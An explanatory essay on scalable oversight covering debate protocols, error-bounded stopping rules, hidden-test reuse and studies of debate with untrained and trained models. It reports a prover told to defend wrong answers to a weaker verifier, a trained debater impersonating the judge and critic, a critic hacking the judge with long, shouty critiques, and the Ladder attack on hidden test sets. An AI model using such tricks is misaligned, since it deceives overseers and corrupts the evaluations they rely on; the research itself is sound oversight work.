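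One error can also affect proofs other than the one that contains it. OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

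Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and use debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. They present this as an optimistic hope, because it works only if the important arguments divide neatly into these two kinds.

Many arguments can be overturned by a single hidden error. In a social science project, support from the literature for a statistical assumption is like a majority vote, in that one flawed study is unlikely to change the outcome. But the result also requires that the agent used the right data, ran the analysis it describes, and didn't try hundreds of subgroups before reporting the most surprising one. A failure in any of these can invalidate the result, and a computer can't check all of them.

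Claims that a contract or program has no faults have the same structure. Having five lawyers vote on each of 1,000 clauses helps no more here than it did with random checks, because it raises the sensitivity from 1,000 to 5,000/3, or about 1,667.

The opposite claim is easy to defend. If Alice says that the contract is unacceptable because of clause 412, only that answer needs checking, and the sensitivity is 1. The protocol therefore needs much less work to confirm a fault someone has found than to confirm that there are none.

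Li and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, consider such a restriction natural when human judgments are uncertain. If a lawyer judges each clause of a contract correctly 99% of the time, independently, the chance of judging 1,000 clauses correctly is about 1 in 23,000. But rejecting the argument doesn't show that the contract is unacceptable, and someone still has to decide whether to sign it.

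Developers face this problem when they argue that an AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* rests on four key claims, all of which the developer must defend. Four necessary claims have a sensitivity of 4, just within the limit. If each rested on four more, and each of those on another four, there would be 64 claims at the bottom, and reading them all would take less work than 293 runs. With ten necessary claims at each split, there would be 1,000 at the bottom, and the protocol would reject the argument at the first split. According to the sketch, prover-estimator debate also gives no answer when an argument is unstable, which is safe but of little use if it happens often.

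A developer can lower the sensitivity by changing the system instead of the argument. Suppose any one of three safeguards would prevent a particular harm, and Alice says that all three work. The conclusion is wrong only if all three fail, so the sensitivity is 1, and if the conclusion is wrong, checking any one safeguard would expose a false claim. However, someone must first accept that each safeguard is sufficient without the others. The protocol takes that rule as given, so Bob's calculation will not reveal whether all three depend on the same monitoring software.

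## Deciding how many checks are enough and how often a test can be reused

A judge who plans 293 runs in advance knows the risk of error before starting. Most reviewers ask a question, read the answer, ask another, and stop when they are satisfied or out of time. A dishonest prover can take advantage of this by trying to satisfy them early. Zhang and colleagues propose a stopping rule with an error bound that holds whenever the reviewer stops and however the prover answers:

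1. The reviewer fixes the claim, a maximum number of rounds, and δ, the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. An evidence value starts at 1.
2. Before each check, the reviewer sets a limit on the chance that a false claim would pass it, allowing for the reviewer's own mistakes.
3. If the claim passes, the reviewer divides the evidence value by that limit. If it fails, the reviewer rejects it.
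4. The reviewer accepts once the evidence value reaches 1/δ. If the rounds run out first, the reviewer rejects.

Suppose an AI agent writes a report with 20 citations and claims that all of them are accurate. For each check, the reviewer draws one citation at random from all 20. If one citation is wrong, the report passes each check with probability 95%, so each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. For δ = 5%, the value has to reach 20, which takes 59 passes.

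### Why the reviewer may stop at any time

If the claim is false, a check multiplies the evidence value by 1/0.95 with probability at most 0.95 and otherwise reduces it to zero. The check therefore does not increase the value on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *supermartingale*.

If 1,000 reviews of false claims each start with a value of 1, their total is 1,000, and on average that total never rises. If more than 50 reviews typically reached 20, those reviews would total more than 1,000. So on average, at most 5% reach 20, no matter when each one does. As in sumcheck, this limit holds whatever the prover has heard so far. The reviewer may give up early, but must not lower the threshold along the way.

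The same idea works for testing a whole AI system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) keeps two evidence values, one against the hypothesis that the system has no failure modes and one against the hypothesis that the auditor will find a failure mode. The auditor may choose each test case based on earlier results and stop at any point.

### Human mistakes limit the length of a review

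Checking all 20 citations once takes less work than making 59 random checks, and it leaves no doubt if the reviewer makes no mistakes. Random checks save work when only larger errors matter. For example, 11 checks are enough if the reviewer only needs to rule out five or more wrong citations, at least a quarter of the list.

A longer review gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake can lead them to reject a true claim. The figures in the table are for a reviewer who gets each check wrong 1% of the time and an agent that always supplies what the reviewer asks for.

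| Review | Checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Chance that a fully accurate report passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, at least one citation wrong | 60 | 5% | 55% |
| Random draws, at least five wrong | 11 | 5% | 90% |
| Every citation once, at least one wrong | 20 | 1% | 82% |

Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes raises the number of checks needed from 59 to 60. The agent can also make mistakes, and if it gives an adequate answer only 98% of the time, the 90% in the second row falls to 72%.

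Zhang and colleagues point out that the soundness target sets the minimum number of checks and the completeness target sets the maximum. If accurate reports must pass at least 80% of the time, a reviewer can make at most 22 random checks. Ruling out five wrong citations takes at least 11 checks, so any number from 11 to 22 works. Ruling out a single wrong citation takes at least 60, so no number of checks meets both targets.

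The rule that one failure means rejection could be relaxed. In the case of five wrong citations, a pass could multiply the evidence value by 1.316 and a failure by 0.04, and the average evidence value for a false claim would still not rise. The report would need 11 passes in a row, or 23 passes if it failed once. With up to 24 checks, an accurate report would pass about 98% of the time, and the limit on false acceptance would still be 5%.

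Splitting a hard check into easy ones can also help. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a claimed product of two 20 × 20 matrices. The first is to multiply the matrices directly. This is exact in theory, but the researchers assume a person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass 6.2% of the time. The second is to multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. Each test catches a wrong product at least half the time, and five tests lower the bound on false acceptance to 3.3%. The reliability figures are assumptions, and direct multiplication would also have met the 5% target if it had been somewhat easier. Their simulations with language models did not use the stopping rule.

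### Following a suspicion

Reviewers want to follow up on odd answers, but a prover can influence which answers look odd. Zhang and colleagues allow follow-up questions if, before each round, the reviewer fixes the probability of making a random check instead. With a probability of one-half and five wrong citations out of 20, a false claim fails each round with probability at least ½ × ¼ = ⅛, even if the follow-up questions never catch anything. A perfect reviewer therefore needs 23 passes, instead of 11 with random checks alone. The prover sees only the question and can't tell whether the reviewer drew it at random.

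When errors are rare, random checking requires many passes. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, random checks alone would need 332 passes, while checking each requirement once would take 100 steps. If only one round in five is random, the number of passes rises to 1,663, and a correct schedule would have practically no chance of passing that many rounds.

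### Resubmitting after a rejection

The 5% limit applies to one review of one claim. An agent that submits 20 false versions, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, gets at least one accepted 64% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say their theorems don't control this error.

One remedy is to divide δ among the attempts. If attempt t gets δ/(t(t + 1)), the shares add up to at most δ however many attempts there are. With five wrong citations and a perfect reviewer, the first attempt then needs 13 checks and the twentieth needs 32. The increase is modest because each review uses new random draws, so knowing which citations the reviewer checked last time doesn't help the adversary. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides its error budget among proposed updates in a similar way. Its guarantee requires the agent to freeze each update before anyone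 collects the sample for testing it.

### What a verdict reveals about a hidden test

New test items are often expensive, so developers reuse a hidden set. Each verdict reveals something about that set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to exploit this in a machine-learning competition.

1. Submit 500 lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

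The final list would score about 58% on the hidden questions, compared with about 52% for the best of the 500 random lists. On new questions, the final list would score 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker only needs to know whether each list scored above half, so reporting pass or fail instead of scores doesn't stop the attack.

Reusing hidden data can mislead honest analysts too. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 variables that were pure noise. The analyst picked 500 that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the hidden data, then tested the resulting classifier on the same hidden data. It scored over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%.

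### How large a reusable test must be

In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) consider a test that must answer k questions, each to within an error of α. The table leaves out constants and, in the last row, smaller logarithmic factors.

| Questions | Test items needed | Going from 100 to 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | log(k)/α² | Twice as many |
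| Adaptive, exact answers | k/α² | 100 times as many |
| Adaptive, answers with added noise | √k/α² | 10 times as many |

The number of test items needed depends mainly on how often earlier answers are used to choose new questions. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues give a method that answers m questions, asked in r adaptive rounds, to within an error of α using about r × log(m)/α² items. A thousand questions chosen in two batches therefore need far fewer items than a thousand chosen one at a time.

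A counting argument from Dwork and colleagues shows how large a test must be when it returns only pass-or-fail verdicts. Once a prover's strategy is fixed, the verdicts so far determine its next submission. A test large enough for every possible sequence of verdicts is therefore large enough for whichever sequence occurs. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the scores of 100 versions of a model are all within five percentage points of their true values.

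| How the developer uses the test | Test items |
|---|---|
| All 100 versions fixed in advance | 1,659 |
| Adaptive, pass or fail, test retired after three passes | 3,143 |
| Adaptive, pass or fail, no limit on passes | 14,601 |
| A new test for every version | 165,900 in total |

Retiring the test after three passes helps so much because few sequences of 100 verdicts contain so few passes.

Hardt and Ullman (2014) prove in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can use a test of n items to give valid answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions. Their attacker recovers the hidden items one at a time from the answers. Once it has nearly all of them, it can easily ask a question that gets a wrong answer. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014)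 lowers the limit to about n², which is roughly the number of questions that adding noise allows. For 1,000 items, that is on the order of a million questions. The attack requires knowledge of the population that the items come from. Few human analysts have this knowledge, but a model that helped write the test might.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed *Thresholdout* to answer many questions while revealing little about the hidden set. It uses a public training set, a hidden set, a threshold and a budget. For each question, such as how often a classifier is right:

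1. It computes the average on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between them with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the hidden average plus noise and takes one unit from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

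Suppose the threshold is four points. If a classifier scores 91% in training and 90% on the hidden set, the test will probably return 91%. If it scores 97% and 88%, the test might return 88.4%, and the budget drops by one.

The noise gives the procedure *differential privacy*, meaning that changing any single hidden item barely changes the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't fit a classifier to particular hidden items. Questions that reveal no overfitting barely increase the number of hidden items needed, because that number grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions.

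With the proof's constants, the guarantee still requires about seven million test items per unit of budget for 1,000 questions, a five-point error and 95% confidence. In the noise experiment, Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 hidden items and weaker settings that the proof doesn't cover. Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score in that experiment, but the analyst wasn't trying to defeat it.

### Reporting only clear improvements

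Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* reveals less by giving a participant a new score only if a submission beats that participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. For k submissions and n test examples, the error grows at most like (log(k)/n)^(1/3). The hardness results don't apply because the Ladder scores only the best submission so far.

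In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the scoring method of the competition site Kaggle became badly misleading as submissions increased, while the Ladder's error stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, so the protection had little downside there.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting argument to AI systems that modify themselves. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and all the rounds used the same hidden test. The paper's method, REUSE, showed the model only which change was adopted, if any, and divided the error budget among all possible histories of such decisions. With ordinary selection rules, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes brought no real improvement. REUSE adopted none of these,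 and its final programs were about as good as the best of the others.

The experiment doesn't show that leaked verdicts caused the bad adoptions, because there were also none under a simpler correction that allowed for the number of comparisons but not for leakage. With 2,000 test items, that correction improved accuracy by only 2.35 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE, probably because REUSE allocates more of its error budget to the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

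### Honest reuse and deliberate attacks

Ordinary test reuse often does less harm than the theory allows. When researchers built new versions of two image tests, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a large study of Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Dwork and colleagues, however, had pointed to Kaggle contests where the final scores frequently revealed overfitting.

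Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Kaggle also ranks participants on a second hidden set at the end, so overfitting to the first set hurts their final ranking. A dishonest prover that only has to pass one test benefits from overfitting to it, as does an attacker who repeatedly probes a deployed defense, so competition results are little evidence of how either would behave.

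### Choosing a protection

Limiting attempts is the simplest protection, but people working together must share one limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer who submits 50 variants of one model under different names should therefore have a single allowance for all of them.

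Coarser feedback also takes little effort, but an honest developer who is told only "fail" doesn't learn what to fix. A separate practice set can provide the details, as long as the final test stays hidden. Adding noise to scores suits large tests with numerical results. On a test of 200 items, chance alone already moves a score by several points, and adding enough noise to hide individual items would make the result useless.

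When new items are easy to get, the safest choice is to draw a new sample after the prover has frozen its submission. A team that reviews a few random files from each pull request can do this every time. If a team has a few thousand test cases that are hard to replace, it would do better to return only pass or fail and retire the set after a few passes.

None of these measures corrects a biased judge. If a reviewer believes any answer that cites a source, a model can learn to cite sources and will do just as well on a new sample as on the old one.

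## Trying the protocol on debaters that have not trained against the judge

Before training models to win debates, researchers usually check whether debate helps a weak judge. The debaters in these tests are people or ready-made language models that have had no practice against the judge. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. If judges do no better after a debate than after a consultancy, adding an opponent has not helped them.

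### Early tests with reading questions

Many of the first experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) concluded that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges who could not see the passage were more accurate after debates between people than after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also found gains with language models as debaters and concluded that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers.

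In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two models that could read a passage each argued for one of two answers. A judge that could not read the passage, and had no training in judging debates, picked the right answer 73.1% of the time, averaged over debaters of varying strength, compared with 67.2% without any arguments.

Later work made these gains look less impressive. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, so some of the gain probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked rather than from better checking. The consultants also had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed a fairer baseline, *open consultancy*, in which the model chooses the answer it argues for. That same year, in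 a study separate from their later training experiment, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave weak judges tasks in which nothing was hidden from them and found small gains or none.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. In their protocol, a model called the proposer writes a solution. A second instance of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Both then speak for two rounds without changing sides, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct.

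The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The judges were sometimes far weaker than the debaters. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

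The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepted every solution from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378, because it would never identify a wrong solution.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
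|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
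| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight comparisons. But in mathematics, consultancy was a weak baseline, because judges did worse after hearing a one-sided defense than after seeing the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 with no arguments, so debate's advantage over consultancy came only from avoiding that harm. Full debate raised the score by more than 0.01 over the solution alone in four of the eight comparisons.

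Where debate helped on code and logic, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. For training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split on code and logic to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In every pair, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also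 did less of their own checking once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking for 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and for 16–31% with one.

Even the successful judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic, since their scores ended up within three points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool a critic are probably harder, which explains part of the drop, but the researchers suspect the judge was mostly "rubber stamping". Such a judge is about as reliable as its critic, so it offers little protection if the critic learns to mislead it.

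The evidence for the two conditions comes from only five pairs of models. The stronger pairs met both conditions and the weaker pairs met neither, so general ability could also explain the results. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt reduced the larger Qwen pair's gain on code from 14 points to 7.3.

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 rewards judges for saying "wrong" more often. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated the macro-F1 of random verdicts that accepted answers at the same rates as the larger Qwen pair on the code problems. Random verdicts would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 points they observed. Accuracy also rose, by about 11 points on the logic puzzles and by 2.5 to 7.6 points in the other three successful comparisons.

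The same reader's more basic objection was that, with a critic that may agree, the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate is not adversarial. The proposer's wrong answers were honest mistakes, and nobody had instructed or trained it to get a false answer past the judge.

### When the gap in ability widens

If debate needs a critic who is better than the judge, a bigger gap in strength between the debaters and the judge might help, but it usually also makes the proposer better at defending wrong answers. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, using four games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a set of war games. They measured the difference in strength with Elo ratings, the system used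 in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at the same rating gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen model grew stronger.

### Answers that survive questioning unchanged

Zhang and colleagues tested a setup with no opponent, in which a weaker model, the verifier, questions the prover directly. The prover gives an answer with checkable subclaims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest part, and the prover can add support or change its answer. If questioning works as a check, the answers the verifier accepts without change should be right more often than the rest.

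They used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Accuracy, accepted unchanged | Accuracy, all others | True first answers accepted unchanged | False first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 66.9% | 14.9% |
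| GPQA | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 3 of 8 |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 73.5% | 36.9% |

On GPQA, acceptance by Haiku was strong evidence that Sonnet was right. On HLE, with the same models and procedure, Haiku accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones. That difference could be chance, but Haiku's approval clearly no longer helped identify true answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims and so challenges only the parts it partly understands. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a pair, separated true answers from false ones much better, but Gemini still accepted more than a third of the false ones.

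In two further tests on GPQA, Zhang and colleagues gave the prover, Sonnet, the correct answer and told it to argue for a wrong one through up to 12 rounds of questioning. The verifier, Haiku, didn't know about the deception. In the first test, it accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In the second, the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), an increase small enough to be chance.

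These rates are lower than the 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted on the same test. This doesn't show that lies are easier to catch than mistakes, because Sonnet had to lie about every question, including the easy ones where Haiku could probably spot a wrong answer, whereas its honest mistakes came from questions it found hard. A dishonest model that could choose when to lie would choose the hard questions. Haiku's caution also led it to accept only two-thirds of Sonnet's true first answers without a change.

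### Safety proposals, which have no answer key

All the tests so far had an answer key. A developer who wants AI systems to plan safety research needs to know which projects are worth doing, and no key exists for that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the judgment of experienced researchers and measured how well language models could predict it.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

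Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with the preferred choice about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and other models scored as low as 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

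The human figure comes from the clearest cases, the judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, where agreement reached 68%. Overall, Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed about two proposals for the same prompt only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterward. The time limits may have lowered agreement. A reader of *TASTE* worked out that each researcher spent about ten minutes on a proposal, including discussion, and thought this too little for a considered opinion. The reader raised the same concern about the models, which used few tokens and could not search the web.

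A low score on TASTE shows that a model disagrees with these researchers, but the researchers could be wrong. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring experiment designs on the results they produce. The best model beat its expert baseline, which was the best of at least two attempts by people with relevant research experience. But designing a productive experiment is a different skill from choosing between written proposals, and many safety proposals concern future risks that no current experiment can settle.

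The TASTE results suggest that debate would currently add little to a safety researcher's judgment of such proposals. Elasky and colleagues' standard is that a critic should be better than the judge it advises, and the best model in TASTE did worse than the people. A critic could still help by pointing out something specific that a reader missed, since some of the researchers' disagreements came from misreading a proposal.

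Models used as judges in place of people would have weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt. A model that trained against such a judge could learn to repeat the prompt's wording instead of proposing better research.

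### Why these results can be too favorable

An untrained model exploits a judge's weakness only by accident. Suppose a judge normally catches 90% of wrong answers but accepts any answer that comes with a table of passed tests. If an untrained model attaches such a table to 2% of its wrong answers, the judge accepts

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8%

of them and looks fairly reliable. A model that has learned to attach the table every time gets all its wrong answers accepted, although the judge hasn't changed.

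The dishonest Sonnet could not learn anything like this, because it argued each question once and got no feedback on which of its defenses had worked. Training would reward the 18 successful defenses and make whatever they had in common more frequent. Zhang and colleagues warn that their two deceptive strategies do not represent every adaptive prover.

The rebuttal results from the code and logic experiments have the same limitation. A rebuttal lets the proposer adapt its argument to the critic's objection, yet in the pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. Good objections may be hard to answer, or the proposers may never have learned which answers persuade this judge. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a single critique as a lower-compute substitute for full debate only when the models are fixed, and they draw no conclusion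 about training.

Using two copies of one model can also hide the problem, because the two sides are about equally persuasive. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on how much stronger one side was than the other. Some of the debaters in that work had trained against a judge or had their arguments selected to convince one.

Untrained debaters can also make a protocol look worse than it is. The gpt-oss critic did not help its judge on code, but training might produce a better critic, or a judge that checks what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both before relying on debate, which requires only a set of problems with known answers. A developer who then trains the proposer would need to repeat the test on its new answers, because the judge may find those harder to judge than the original ones.

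## Trying the protocol on debaters trained to win

Training debaters against a judge gives them feedback on which of their arguments worked. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models with this feedback and found that it made the judge more accurate. Earlier training at Anthropic had not improved judge accuracy.

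The debaters were copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They could read a short story that the judge saw only in quotations, and each defended an assigned answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts. Its accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters trained. When the researchers trained consultants instead, the judge's accuracy did not improve.

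The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story. Their arguments that won with this judge also won with a different one. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had probably learned tricks that suited one judge.

Replying to the opponent seems to have contributed little. Judges were right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, 75% after reading consultants for both answers side by side, and 77% after a debate. Verdicts were equally accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment also couldn't show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

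### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues measured this directly in an experiment at Google DeepMind, published in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The model began training slightly below that level and soon passed it.

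In protocol A, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In protocol AB, Bob criticizes the solution before the judge decides. In protocol ABA, Alice also replies to Bob. One model plays both roles and learns from both. If Alice's reward is r, Bob's is 1 − r. Each player can reason privately before writing.

After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth is. They therefore don't consider Bob's lying a failure as long as Alice's answers become more accurate.

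| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (A) | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic (AB) | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45.

The two-point gain is uncertain because it comes from only three runs of protocol A, four of AB and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

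Comparing the protocols at their peaks makes protocol A look better than it would be in practice. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and a developer who had one would train on it. Without a key, the developer would probably train past the peak, where accuracy fell under protocol A and held steady under AB. But debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

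To follow the quality of the judge's verdicts, the researchers used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects. Perfect verdicts score 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth score 0. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 6 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.74. If Alice then learns to be more persuasive and the judge accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, her average reward rises from 0.71 to 0.96, while the coefficient falls to 0.20. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily under protocol A and stayed level for much longer under AB.

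### How Alice fooled the judge

Under protocol A, Alice learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Under protocol AB, Alice did not learn to impersonate anyone, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

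A trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practiced. The model that learned from the judge had a smaller gap in reward between new and practiced problems. They conclude that fooling a judge generalizes more easily than solving mathematics, so a fairly small number of problems where the judge can be fooled might affect a model's behavior broadly.

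Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than asking about one solution at a time. Making Alice write short, numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy then fell faster. A judge as capable as the model may not be enough either. Zhou (2026) reports in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model against its own verdicts also makes its answers more convincing but not more correct.

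### Critics hack the judge too

In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge favored long critiques whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues got their main results only after penalizing critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

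The limit did not make Bob honest. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which Bob demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution and claimed it had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, since he received more reward when the judge rejected an answer. A 150-word critique may also be too short to explain a subtle mistake.

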